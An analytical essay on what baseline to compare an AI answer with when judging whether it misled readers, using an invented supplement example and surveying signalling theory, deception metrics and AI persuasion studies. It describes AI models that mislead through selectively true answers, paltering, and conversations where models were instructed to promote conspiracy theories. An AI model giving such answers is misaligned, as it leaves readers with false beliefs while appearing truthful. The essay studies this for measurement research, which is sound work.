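# What an AI answer should be compared with when judging whether it gave readers a false belief

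## The question and a running example

People now put many factual questions to AI systems. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users in 2025, and most of their messages ask for information or practical guidance. When a reader holds a false belief after reading an answer, the answer may not be the source of that belief, though it is natural to blame the system or the company that built it. The reader may have believed the same thing for years, or she may have been about to pick it up from the next web page.

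"The answer gave her a false belief" means that her belief is worse than it would have been in some alternative situation, which the sentence doesn't name. Two people can agree on what the answer said, what the reader now believes and what is true, and still disagree about whether the answer misled her, because they have different alternatives in mind. The alternative situation that someone uses for the comparison is the *baseline*.

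### The supplement case

This example and its numbers are invented. Readers ask an AI assistant whether a supplement prevents heart attacks. It does not. The assistant correctly replies that in one trial, people who took the supplement had lower cholesterol after twelve weeks. The reply leaves out the larger trials that counted heart attacks and found just as many among people who took the supplement as among those who took a placebo. After reading the reply, 65% of readers believe the supplement prevents heart attacks.

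Just before they asked, 60% believed it. Had the assistant given no answer, the readers would have searched for themselves, run into the pages of companies that sell the supplement, and 70% would have ended up believing the claim. Had they read a fixed, neutral answer to the same question instead, 45% would have. And after the best honest answer available to the assistant, one that mentioned the heart-attack trials, the figure would have been 15%. (Some readers will go on believing in a supplement whatever anyone tells them.)

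| Baseline | The reader's belief in the alternative situation | Readers who believe the false claim | Difference from the actual 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior baseline | just before the answer | 60% | +5 points |
| No-answer baseline | had the system given no answer | 70% | −5 points |
| Reference-answer baseline | after a fixed, neutral answer to the same question | 45% | +20 points |
| Honest-answer baseline | after the best honest answer available to the system | 15% | +50 points |

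One answer and one set of readers yield four verdicts, which differ even in direction. Someone defending the assistant will cite the −5, which means that people who asked it ended up slightly better informed than they would have been on their own. A critic will cite the +50, and both numbers are correct.

The last column comes from a single subtraction:

*difference = belief error after the answer − belief error under the baseline*

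*Belief error* is the distance between what readers believe and the truth. In the supplement case, it is the percentage of readers who believe the false claim. A positive difference means the answer left readers further from the truth than the baseline would have, and a negative difference means it left them closer. The first term is 65 in every row of the table, so the disagreement comes entirely from the term being subtracted.

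The same subtraction works for one reader. The natural measure is her *credence*, or how probable she thinks a claim is, from 0 to 1. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, describe a participant who began with a credence of 0.49 that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. It rose to 0.99 after a conversation with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for the theory, then fell to 0.10 after a second conversation that corrected the model's false claims. A false claim has a truth value of 0, so the belief error equals the credence; for a true claim, it is 1 minus the credence. The first conversation therefore added 0.50 of error compared with the participant's initial belief.

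A head count like the 65% is cruder than an average of credences. If a believer is anyone with a credence above one half, a reader who drops from 0.9 to 0.6 has moved a good way towards the truth but still counts as one of the 65%. The supplement case uses the head count because it makes the arithmetic easy to follow and because the choice of baseline arises in the same way for both measures.

### Where the baseline figure comes from

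Statisticians met this problem long before AI assistants existed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause", and thought that general discussions of causation paid this fact too little attention. In his model, which he credits mainly to the statistician Donald Rubin, each person has two potential outcomes, one if she receives the treatment and one if she receives the control. The effect of the treatment on her is the first outcome minus the second, so it can change when the control changes, even if the treatment stays the same.

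*Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) puts this in terms closer to the four rows above. An experimenter picks one of several possible treatments as the reference for judging the rest, typically no treatment, a placebo or a standard treatment. A pill can look good in a trial against no treatment and poor in a trial against the standard drug without either trial being wrong, because each compares the pill with something different. The claim "the answer misled her" is harder to interpret because, unlike a trial report, it doesn't specify the comparison.

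Three of the four baselines are *counterfactual*, meaning they concern what would have happened if something had been different. The readers did get an answer, so the 70% who would have believed the claim without one belong to a situation that never occurred. The prior baseline, however, is what readers actually believed a few minutes earlier, which a survey can record. That convenience may partly explain why the typical study of AI persuasion, as Jones and colleagues describe the field, asks participants how strongly they agree with a statement before and after they talk to the model.

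We can't observe a single reader's counterfactual belief, because she either read the answer or didn't. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One way around it, which he called the statistical solution, is to estimate an average effect across many readers. Researchers show the answer to some readers, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups. If readers are assigned at random, the second group's average belief estimates what the first group would have believed on average without the answer.

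An average doesn't show how many readers the answer affected, though. The −5 of the no-answer baseline could arise if, of every hundred readers, 55 would believe the claim with or without the answer, 20 would reject it either way, 10 believe it only because they read the answer, and 15 would have believed it only if left to search. That makes 65 believers with the answer and 70 without, yet the answer still gave ten readers a false belief. The same totals would also arise if the answer convinced nobody of the false claim and steered five readers away from it, or if it convinced 30 and steered away 35. Greenland and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a treatment changes every person's outcome but leaves the average unchanged. Group percentages can therefore support a claim about the answer's readers as a whole, but they cannot establish the stronger claim that it gave a particular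 reader a false belief.

Counterfactual figures are hard to estimate, and real estimates have error bars. To set that problem aside, we assume in the supplement case that the five percentages are measured and exact, the claim about heart attacks is false, and the cholesterol finding is true. If two people still disagree about whether the answer misled its readers, they disagree about what it should be compared with.

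### Three questions in the word "misled"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "misled." Saying that an assistant misled its readers could mean that the readers' beliefs got worse, that the answer caused the false belief, or that the assistant is at fault. People switch between these meanings without noticing, but the supplement case shows that some of these claims can be true without the others.

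*Did the belief get worse?* Yes, it got worse by 5 points. This compares two moments in time and doesn't show why the belief changed. If every reader had seen an advertisement for the supplement while the answer was loading, the figures could still have been 60% and 65%.

Holland's remark applies here, because whether the answer caused false belief depends on what we compare it with. The answer reduced false belief compared with giving no answer, but raised it by 20 points compared with the neutral answer.

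*Is the speaker at fault?* Answering this question requires a standard for what the speaker ought to have said, and usually some facts about what the speaker knew or was trying to do. A percentage can't settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives two cases in which a speaker causes a false belief without deserving much blame. In the first, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Friday on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul comes to believe that the talk is about C. S. Lewis. In the second, Steffi mistakenly thinks that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, and he believes her.

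Philosophers disagree about whether Steffi has *deceived* Paul. The dictionary definition of deception that the entry starts from, "to cause to believe what is false", includes both cases, and some philosophers accept that. Many others hold that deceiving has to be intentional, and use "mislead" as the broader word for causing false beliefs with or without intent. This distinction is sensible, but it means that "misled" alone implies no judgment of the speaker, whereas in everyday use it usually implies an accusation. Even the dictionary definition implies a comparison, because of the verb "to cause". Formal definitions of AI deception have to make that comparison explicit by writing some baseline into an equation.

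Fault can also be present where the other two are missing. Suppose the readers' belief had not moved at all, and they would have done worse with no answer. An assistant that knew of the heart-attack trials and kept quiet about them would still be at fault. The +50 is relevant here because it measures how much better an honest reply would have served the readers. It is only evidence about fault, because the gap would be just as wide if the assistant had the trials among its sources and misread them.

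### Why true but selective answers make the choice pressing

The assistant's reply contains no sentence that a fact-checker could mark false, so whatever is wrong with it lies in what readers came to believe, compared with what they would have believed in some alternative situation. If the assistant had instead told readers that the supplement prevents heart attacks, we could object to that sentence simply because it is false, though we would still need a baseline to say how it changed anyone's beliefs.

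Speakers who do this on purpose are *paltering*, which means using true statements to convey something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an academic who books a restaurant table as "Dr." hoping the staff will take her for a wealthy physician. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) extends the term to AI text that uses partial truths to mislead or to obscure essential ones. A speaker can also mislead this way without intending to. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) imagine a seller who says truthfully that a house has many bathrooms. The buyer wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms and goes to view a house she has no use for. In their other example, the seller of a small house with many bedrooms lies and calls it big. The buyer cares about bedrooms, and the lie moves her closer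 to the truth about them. Checking only whether each sentence is true would clear the first seller and fault the second, although only the first misled the buyer about the bedrooms.

There is experimental evidence that selective use of true claims changes what people believe. In one study, Costello and colleagues had participants discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which was instructed to argue for the theory using only accurate and truthful arguments. An automated fact-check rated 5.9% of the model's claims false, against 22.8% without that instruction. Belief in the theories, about nine in ten of which the same kind of check classed as false, still rose by roughly 4.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The rise was 11.9 points without the restriction, so requiring truthfulness made the model less persuasive. The remaining false claims don't seem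 to explain the 4.6-point rise, because belief rose by about 5 points in the quarter of restricted conversations with the most accurate claims, which the researchers examined after the fact.

The 4.6 is itself a before-and-after figure. Costello and colleagues did not include a group that had no conversation, because earlier experiments of the same design had found almost no change in people who talked to the model about something unrelated. That reason doesn't apply to the supplement case, because without the AI's answer the readers would have searched for one themselves.

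An answer can also be selective in subtler ways than leaving facts out. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave language models 160 scenarios, each with three facts for a decision and three against, and had every model summarise the facts twice. One summary was neutral. For the other, the model played an institution's employee with an objective such as encouraging people to sign up. When given an objective, the models rarely dropped the unfavourable facts, but they put the favourable ones earlier and used kinder words, along the lines of calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". *JANUS* scores the wording rather than readers' beliefs, so it doesn't show how much such a summary would change what anyone believes. Even judging the wording slanted required a comparison, and *JANUS* used the same model's neutral summary of the same six facts.

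## Comparing with what the reader believed before

The supplement answer misled its readers under the prior baseline, though only by 5 points. The subtraction is easy, but this baseline leads to some odd verdicts. Philosophers who study signalling, much of it between animals, found several of them.

### Signals that move probabilities the wrong way

The philosopher Brian Skyrms wanted an account of deception that would cover fireflies and even bacteria, which can hardly intend anything. In the model he used in *Signals* (2010), a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who can't observe the state and then acts. Each possible state has some probability from the receiver's standpoint, and the signal changes these probabilities. Skyrms counted a signal as misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. He called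 it deception when a sender does this systematically in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

The signal is the only thing that happens to the receiver in this model. His belief beforehand is therefore the same as the belief he would have had without a signal, so the prior and no-answer baselines give the same number. In the supplement case the two baselines differ (60% and 70%), so a definition that works in the model may not work in cases like that.

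The model also has an internal problem. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, describe a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. A player lifts the third cup and finds nothing, so her probabilities for the three cups go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). Suppose the ball is under the second cup. She now gives the correct cup a higher probability and knows one place where the ball isn't. But her probability for the first cup, which is also empty, has risen from 1/3 to 1/2 as well, so by Skyrms's definition, seeing the empty third cup misled her.

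Fallis and Lewis think this is plainly wrong, and they show that the definition has stranger results. Suppose the first of three possible states is true. One piece of evidence changes their probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), which is misleading by Skyrms's test because the second state became more probable. Further evidence changes them to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which is also misleading because the third state became more probable. Yet the two pieces of evidence together aren't misleading, because they raise the probability of the true state and lower the probability of both false ones.

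They fix this by calling a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. That requires a measure of inaccuracy, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. The *Brier rule* adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the truth, with the true state counting as 1 and the others as 0. The *logarithmic rule* uses only the probability of the true state. Under both rules, the player with the cups ends up better informed (her Brier score falls from 0.67 to 0.50), and Fallis and Lewis report that every proposed measure gives the same result. For a yes-or-no claim, the choice of measure can't affect whether the receiver's probabilities count as more or less accurate, because any probability the true answer loses goes to the false one.

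Under the repair, Skyrms's own main example no longer counts as deception. Fallis and Lewis retell it using an animal species with three equally common types of female. The male has to choose where to mate. Each cell of the table lists the female's payoff first.

| Type of female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
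| Purely aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal. A male who receives it can rule out a purely aquatic female but can't tell the other two types apart, so he goes to the beach for a guaranteed payoff of 8. Skyrms considers this deception, but Fallis and Lewis see it as another case like the cup game, and think the male has learned something.

Skyrms compared the male's *belief* with what it was before the signal, but he compared *payoffs* with what each animal would have got if the male had known the truth. By that second standard, an amphibious female gains (10 instead of 2) and the male loses (8 instead of 10). But the male's average payoff is higher with signals (8.7) than without them (6.7). In another of Fallis and Lewis's games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4. She would have got 0 if the receiver had known the truth and 12 if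 her signal had carried no information, so whether she benefited depends on which of these we compare with.

The repair has a drawback, which Fallis and Lewis accept. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males who come. Once the mimicry has existed long enough, evolution will have adjusted the males' responses to the risk. The flash then lets a male rule out that nobody is there, without changing the relative odds of a mate and a predator. His probabilities have become more accurate, so by this standard the female that eats him hasn't misled him. Fallis and Lewis call her sneaky rather than deceptive, and note that the flash did mislead males when the mimicry was new.

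A selective answer can pass their test in the same way. Suppose a reader of the supplement answer starts with three possibilities, each at 1/3: the supplement does nothing, it only lowers cholesterol, or it lowers cholesterol and prevents heart attacks. In fact it only lowers cholesterol. The assistant's true reply rules out "does nothing" and leaves the other two at 1/2 each. These are the same numbers as in the cups example, so she counts as better informed. But she asked about heart attacks, and her belief about them has become less accurate, because her credence that the supplement prevents them has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

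Fallis and Lewis ask how eliminating a false state could take us further from the truth, and this is one way it can. Their test scores the whole set of possibilities, so this doesn't refute them. But anyone judging an AI answer against the reader's prior beliefs has to decide which set of possibilities to score, and that decision can reverse the verdict even though the prior beliefs stay the same.

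### Misleading signals in a fair arrangement

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez objects to describing single signals as manipulative, because sender and receiver care about the whole system that connects states to actions, and a single signal is only part of it. He doesn't dispute that Skyrms's definition captures part of what we mean by deception.

Martínez's example uses the same payoffs as the mating game. Some ways of signalling suit the females best and others suit the males best, and he picks the one exactly halfway between as a fair compromise. In it, a terrestrial female sends the "beach" signal 70% of the time and an amphibious female sends it 30% of the time. Otherwise each sends a signal that leads the male where he most wants to go. By the payoff table, the females average 7.3 and the males 9.3. Both would accept this arrangement over having no signals, when they average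 4 and 6.7.

Suppose that an amphibious female sends the "beach" signal. The male's probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.7, 0.3, 0), so the probability he gives the true state drops from 1/3 to 0.3. Skyrms's definition therefore counts the signal as misleading. Fallis and Lewis's repair doesn't help here, because the repaired definition also counts the signal as misleading. Martínez checks this with the Brier rule, the logarithmic rule and the spherical rule, which is another standard measure of accuracy.

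The logarithmic and Brier rules disagree about the "water" signal in the same arrangement. When an amphibious female sends it, the male's probabilities become roughly (0, 0.41, 0.59). This is an improvement under the logarithmic rule, since the true state has become more probable and one false state has been ruled out. Under the Brier rule it is slightly worse, with the score rising from 0.67 to 0.69, because so much probability is now on the remaining false state. Comparing with the prior alone therefore doesn't settle whether the signal misled him.

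*Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, a forum post about Martínez's paper, takes the opposite side and accepts that a single signal in a shared code can be deceptive. Its author grants that people who communicate have different interests, but wants to keep the distinction between descriptions that someone has shaped to reflect the world and descriptions that someone has shaped to control what others do. That seems right to me as far as blame is concerned,

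 but it leaves Martínez's point about measurement standing. A way of communicating can make listeners better informed on average and still leave some of them worse informed on a given occasion. An assistant that keeps its answers short will now and then mislead a reader, by this baseline, even if readers on the whole would choose short answers.

### Before-and-after scores for AI speakers

AI researchers have expressed the prior baseline in numbers that a computer can calculate for each conversation. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a seller, Sam, who tells a buyer, Luca, about some features of a house. Luca updates his beliefs and decides whether to go to a viewing. Under the paper's definition, Sam is deceptive if Luca ends up with less reward than he would have got by acting on his prior beliefs, and the difference is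 Luca's *regret*. Reward can be whatever Luca cares about, so regret can measure how much worse his decision turns out or, if reward is the accuracy of his beliefs, how much his belief error has increased over the prior baseline.

In words, the formula they print is:

*regret = reward after hearing the speaker − reward from acting on prior beliefs*

The paper's text calls a speaker deceptive when regret is positive and altruistic when it is negative, which seems backwards for this formula. Suppose Luca would have stayed at home (reward 0), but Sam's remarks send him to a useless viewing (reward −1). The printed formula gives a regret of −1, which would make Sam altruistic. Swapping the two terms gives +1, which fits the text, so the mistake is probably in the formula rather than the idea.

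Abdulhai and colleagues also say that deception has occurred if the listener would have been better off not interacting with the speaker. They treat not interacting as equivalent to acting on prior beliefs. As in Skyrms's model, the two are equivalent only if the listener would have learned nothing elsewhere, but the supplement readers would have searched.

In a test of whether regret matches what people call deceptive, 50 people rated conversations from 1 to 5. Each person rated ten conversations in each of three scenarios (a house sale, a consultation with a nutritionist, and small talk between colleagues), for a total of 1,500 ratings. The table gives the correlation of each score with the human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

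| Scenario | Regret over outcome | Regret over belief | Both combined | GPT-4's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Belief matched the ratings better than outcome did in all three scenarios, and GPT-4 did better than LLaMA and Google's Bard, the other two language models the researchers tried. The combined score has a built-in advantage because the researchers used regression to find the best mix of belief and outcome. Even so, 0.37 for nutrition advice is a weak match. A before-and-after loss was only a small part of what people had in mind when they called a nutritionist deceptive.

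A year later, Abdulhai and colleagues scored whole conversations between language models. One model plays a speaker, such as a seller or a charity worker, and another plays the listener. The truth is a list of yes-or-no facts, and a language model estimates what the listener believes about each fact before the conversation and after every turn. They then calculate two scores, where *n* is the number of the speaker's turns:

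*deceptive regret = (1/n) × the sum of the sizes of all belief changes, turn by turn*

*belief misalignment = (1/n) × (distance from the truth at the end − distance from the truth at the start)*

Belief misalignment is the prior-baseline difference from the supplement table, divided by the number of turns. Deceptive regret also uses the prior belief, but it has no term for the truth, so a listener who learns many facts scores as high as one who comes to believe as many falsehoods. In one example, an honest seller describes a house to a buyer who starts with two false beliefs out of five and ends with none. Over three turns, the buyer's beliefs change by 2, 3 and 1 features, so deceptive regret is 2, near the top of its usual range of 0 to 2.5. Belief misalignment is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67, which correctly shows an improvement.

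Twenty annotators rated 60 dialogues, 15 from each of four tasks, so that the scores could be compared with human judgment. Belief misalignment correlated best with their ratings, at 0.788, followed by deceptive regret at 0.738. Three scores based on the speaker's statements and not the listener's beliefs had lower correlations, between 0.584 and 0.672. This supports the idea that people care about what happens to the listener. It is much weaker evidence that they care about the direction of the change, because a score that ignores direction did nearly as well. With 60 dialogues, a rough 95% interval around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes 0.738.

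### Where zero lies on the scale

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models with no instruction to deceive had an average belief misalignment of 0.41, which they take as evidence of "non-trivial levels of deception". The raw score can be negative, but they rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so the meaning of 0.41 depends on the rescaling rule. Their appendix A.11 shows that adding up the changes turn by turn gives the same total as subtracting the starting value from the final value, but it doesn't give the rescaling rule.

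If they rescaled the scores linearly from the full theoretical range, no change in belief would be 0.5, because that range extends equally far in both directions. According to the appendix, raw scores in the house task generally run from −1 to 0.5. If they used that range instead, no change would be about 0.67. The house task's average was 0.42, below both points, so with either range the average listener in that task finished closer to the truth than he started. The overall average of 0.41 would also be an improvement if they used the theoretical range. A non-linear rule, such as one that counts every improvement as zero, could make their interpretation correct, but they don't describe one.

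The same doubt applies to the paper's headline result on training. The paper reports that reinforcement learning, with belief misalignment as the penalty, reduced deception by 77.6% compared with a standard instruction-tuned model, from 0.49 to 0.11. That percentage makes sense only if 0 means no deception. If 0.5 means no change, the standard model left listeners about as well informed as before, and the trained model informs them much better. That would be a good result, but it would be wrong to describe it as a 77.6% reduction in deception.

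None of this affects the correlations with human ratings, since a linear rescaling doesn't change a correlation. The finding that models deceive in about 26% of turns is also unaffected. That figure matches the average, over the four tasks, of a score for which a language model judged whether each statement was deceptive, without using a baseline.

One more result should make us cautious about the belief score. In the house task, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.47 when the researchers told it to lie and 0.75 when they told it to be honest. They suggest that the model may have overcorrected, as people sometimes do when they try not to think of something. The score, which depends on one model's estimates of another model's beliefs, may also be a poor measure of deception here.

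### A false belief the reader already had

Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.9 that the supplement prevents heart attacks, and it is still 0.9 after she reads the assistant's reply about cholesterol. The difference from the prior baseline is zero, so by this measure the answer didn't mislead her. The more mistaken a reader is to begin with, the less an answer can increase her error. If her credence is already 1, her error can't increase at all, so no answer can count as misleading her.

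This situation isn't rare. Of every hundred readers in the supplement case, at least 25 must have believed the claim both before and after the answer, and as many as 60 may have. None of them count toward the +5.

The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who classified kinds of deception in 1977, would have judged the assistant more harshly. They counted causing someone to keep a false belief as deception, as well as causing her to acquire one. They also included cases in which a speaker stops someone from gaining a true belief, or lets her continue in a false one by saying nothing. Most philosophers define deception more narrowly, as Fallis and Lewis point out. They say that a person who merely prevents someone from learning the truth is keeping her in the dark, which may be bad but isn't deception.

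Abdulhai and colleagues give an example that falls into this gap, though they present it as a success for their score. A charity worker talks to a possible donor and avoids mentioning that the charity hasn't yet helped 100 children and has no large team. They write that the donor "is led to believe" otherwise,

 and the dialogue's belief misalignment of 0.25 seems to bear this out. But by their own figures, the donor held both of those false beliefs before the charity worker said a word. She was wrong about them at the start and wrong about them at the end, so they add nothing to the score. The 0.25 comes from two other facts. The donor wrongly concludes that the charity is new and has high administrative costs, and she stops believing in a planned community kitchen that the charity worker has praised throughout. The score is positive, as the researchers hoped, but not because of the omission.

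We could drop the subtraction and use the final belief error alone. Abdulhai and colleagues seem to do this in another example, where a laptop buyer ends up with three false beliefs out of five and the score is 0.6. This method counts the false beliefs a speaker leaves in place, but it also makes the speaker responsible for everything the listener got wrong beforehand. The supplement answer would get 65 points of blame, and even the best honest answer would get 15.

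Chisholm and Feehan's wording suggests comparing what someone believes now with what she would have believed otherwise. Causing her to keep a belief means doing something without which she would have given it up, and we can't learn whether she would have from a record of what she believed a few minutes ago. Before-and-after accounts of harm have the same difficulty with someone who keeps a patient from recovering. Other definitions include an alternative explicitly. In his, for example, the economist Joel Sobel compares a message with others that the speaker could have sent.

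### Honest evidence that points the wrong way

Using the prior baseline can also mean blaming a speaker who did nothing wrong. In a variant of the supplement case, only one trial has ever counted heart attacks. It was a good trial, of a kind that gets the right result nine times out of ten, but this time, by chance, fewer people in the supplement group had heart attacks. The assistant reports the result accurately and leaves nothing out. A reader who starts with a credence of 0.5 that the supplement works and reasons correctly will end at 0.9. The supplement doesn't work, so her belief error has risen by 0.4, far more than most selective answers would raise it.

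If "misled" means only that her belief got worse, this verdict is correct, because the evidence did mislead her. But it would be absurd to call the assistant deceptive. A developer who trained a model to avoid making beliefs worse in this way would be teaching it to withhold good evidence whenever that evidence happened to point to a false conclusion.

One reply is to define deception by what the speaker expects. A speaker deceives a listener if the speaker expects the statement to leave the listener further from the truth, whether or not it does. Suppose the assistant also began at 0.5 and moved to 0.9 after seeing the trial. By its own estimate, there is a 0.9 chance that the reader's new error will be 0.1 and a 0.1 chance that it will be 0.9, so her expected error falls from 0.5 to 0.18. The assistant expects to help, so it isn't deceiving her, even though her error actually goes up.

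The definition has to refer to the truth and not just to the speaker's opinion. A driver who describes a strange noise to a mechanic may expect him to reach a different conclusion from hers. She isn't deceiving him, because she expects his conclusion to be closer to the truth than hers.

Judging by what the speaker expected separates the unlucky report from Martínez's example. The amphibious female who sends the "beach" signal knows which type she is. If she could form expectations, she would expect the male to give the truth a lower probability than before, even though the overall arrangement is fair. But under this test we can no longer identify deception from the reader's beliefs alone. We also need to know what the speaker predicted, and it may be unclear whether a language model made any prediction about the reader.

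Expected misinformation also uses readers' beliefs before the statement as the baseline. By this definition, an assistant that knows about the heart-attack trials and expects its cholesterol answer to move readers from 60% to 65% is deceiving them. If it expects the answer to move them from 60% to 55%, it isn't deceiving them, even though it could have brought them down to 15%. If it expects convinced readers to stay convinced, it can leave out the trials without deceiving them, because it expects no change in their belief.

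## Comparing with no answer at all

A patient has a disease that makes her feel worse every week. Her doctor treats her, and she keeps getting worse, but more slowly than she would have without the treatment. The philosopher Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, uses this case against accounts that measure harm by comparing how someone is doing with how they were doing before. Those accounts imply that the treatment harmed her, when the disease did. He concludes that a good baseline holds external factors constant.

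The supplement readers resemble this patient. Their belief in the false claim rose from 60% to 65% after they read the assistant's answer, but it would have risen to 70% if they had searched themselves. The answer's *effect* (belief error after the answer minus belief error under the no-answer baseline) is therefore −5 points, which counts in the answer's favor.

A randomised trial of the answer would estimate the same figure, provided the control group did what readers actually do when they get no answer. But the term "no answer" doesn't specify what readers do instead.

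### What the reader does instead

Without an answer, she may do nothing and keep believing what she believed before. The no-answer baseline equals the prior baseline only in this case, and the effect is then +5. Abdulhai and colleagues assume this case in their regret score, which is reasonable for idle questions that the reader wouldn't bother to look up.

A reader who gets no AI answer will probably look elsewhere if she cares about the question. Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested what people do without Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. As they explain on ProMarket, they had volunteers install a browser extension that removed the summaries for some users and left Google unchanged for others, and observed everyone for two weeks. According to the trade site PPC Land, there were 1,065 users, and an Overview reduced clicks on ordinary search results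 by 39.8%, which means people clicked about two-thirds more often when the Overview was missing. Clicks on advertisements didn't change. The experiment shows that many people replace a missing AI answer with other sources, but it recorded clicks rather than beliefs, so we don't know what they learned from the extra pages.

The assistant might also refuse, for example by replying that it can't discuss the supplement. The reader may then suspect that the supplement is dangerous, or that someone is hiding a cure. An error message would give her no such hint, because it would look the same whatever the truth about the supplement. A developer deciding whether the assistant should answer or refuse therefore needs to compare the answer's effect on readers' beliefs with what readers believe after a refusal and anything they then look up, rather than with the beliefs of people who never opened the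 assistant.

### The same answer among better sources

Suppose the supplement readers live in a country where the first search result is a clear page about the supplement from the health service. If they searched instead of asking the assistant, only 40% would believe the false claim. The assistant gives the same answer as before, and 65% believe the claim after reading it.

| Readers who would believe the claim after their own search | Readers who believe it after the answer | Effect |
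|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | −5 points |
| 65% | 65% | 0 |
| 40% | 65% | +25 points |

The same answer counts as slightly helpful in one country and badly misleading in the other. This difference is appropriate when deciding whether people should have the assistant at all, because taking it away would increase false belief in the first country and reduce it in the second. But it is an odd way to judge the answer itself. A company could improve its score by offering the assistant only where the rest of the web is bad, and the score would also improve whenever another seller published a misleading page.

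Pooling the countries hides the difference. If half the readers come from each, the average effect is +10, which describes neither group.

It can also be unclear which sources count as external. For Immerman, the patient's disease is external because the treatment didn't cause it and it would have been there anyway. A seller's page is external to the assistant's answer in the same way. But if the seller used the same assistant to write the page, or the search engine's summary comes from the same model, the page would still exist without this one answer, though perhaps not without the assistant. The −5 could then be right for the answer but not for the assistant as a whole.

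### What control groups were free to do

The trials closest to the supplement case come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the main trial, 1,147 UK residents rated their agreement with true and false statements about four political topics (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). They then researched two of the topics, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), while the control group searched the internet without AI. Both groups spent about 15 to 20 minutes on the task, with the chatbot users a little faster.

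This design contains two no-answer baselines. The control group shows what people learn from their own search, and the two topics that each participant didn't research show roughly what people would believe if their beliefs hadn't changed. Compared with the unresearched topics, research widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). The extra benefit of using a chatbot rather than a search engine was 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13). So the chatbot users learned something, but they would probably have learned about as much from a search engine.

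Luettgau and colleagues had decided beforehand that any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would be negligible. Their interval covers that whole range, and they take this as support for there being no difference. But the usual rule requires the interval to fit inside the negligible range, and one that extends past both ends leaves the question open. A difference of 0.13 would be half the benefit of doing any research at all.

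The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary for general readers, concludes that worries about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated". That is reasonable for these topics, because searching improved people's beliefs and the chatbots roughly matched it. Finding no difference between chatbots and search wouldn't be reassuring on a topic where search misleads people, since the chatbot could be misleading them just as badly. Luettgau and colleagues also point out that most search engines now show AI summaries, so the AI-free search in their study is no longer what most people would use instead of a chatbot.

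The researchers ran a further trial with 1,711 participants, some of whom talked to a version of GPT-4o that argued for one side of an issue using only accurate information. Its arguments resemble the supplement answer, and they changed belief in the true and false statements no more than ordinary GPT-4o did. But the researchers chose the side at random, so arguments that moved people towards the truth could have cancelled out those that moved people away from it.

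In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative survey experiments, on US crime rates and vaccine safety. They assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google Search, or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but their learning did not differ substantively from that of Google users. The comparison with no help can be cited as evidence that chatbots inform the public, but it describes people who otherwise couldn't look anything up.

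A comparison with no answer should specify when beliefs were measured, because a control group whose beliefs stay fixed during a survey can change them over the following week. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore, using real photographs with false captions. One group went through a five-step dialogue with a fact-checking chatbot, the control group got no correction, and other groups got links or a written explanation. Straight afterwards, the chatbot group was better than the control group at telling true from false, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Participants then read whatever they liked for a week, by the end of which that advantage had gone and the chatbot group had lost ground relative to the control group.

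Some control groups that seem to receive no answer receive something else instead. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, the control participants also talked to an AI, but about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. These conversations should barely change the conspiracy belief, while matching the experience of chatting with a machine. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search pages with or without an AI summary, and the summaries shifted attitudes towards the stance they took. The comparison page had no AI text, but reading a mock page involves much less than searching.

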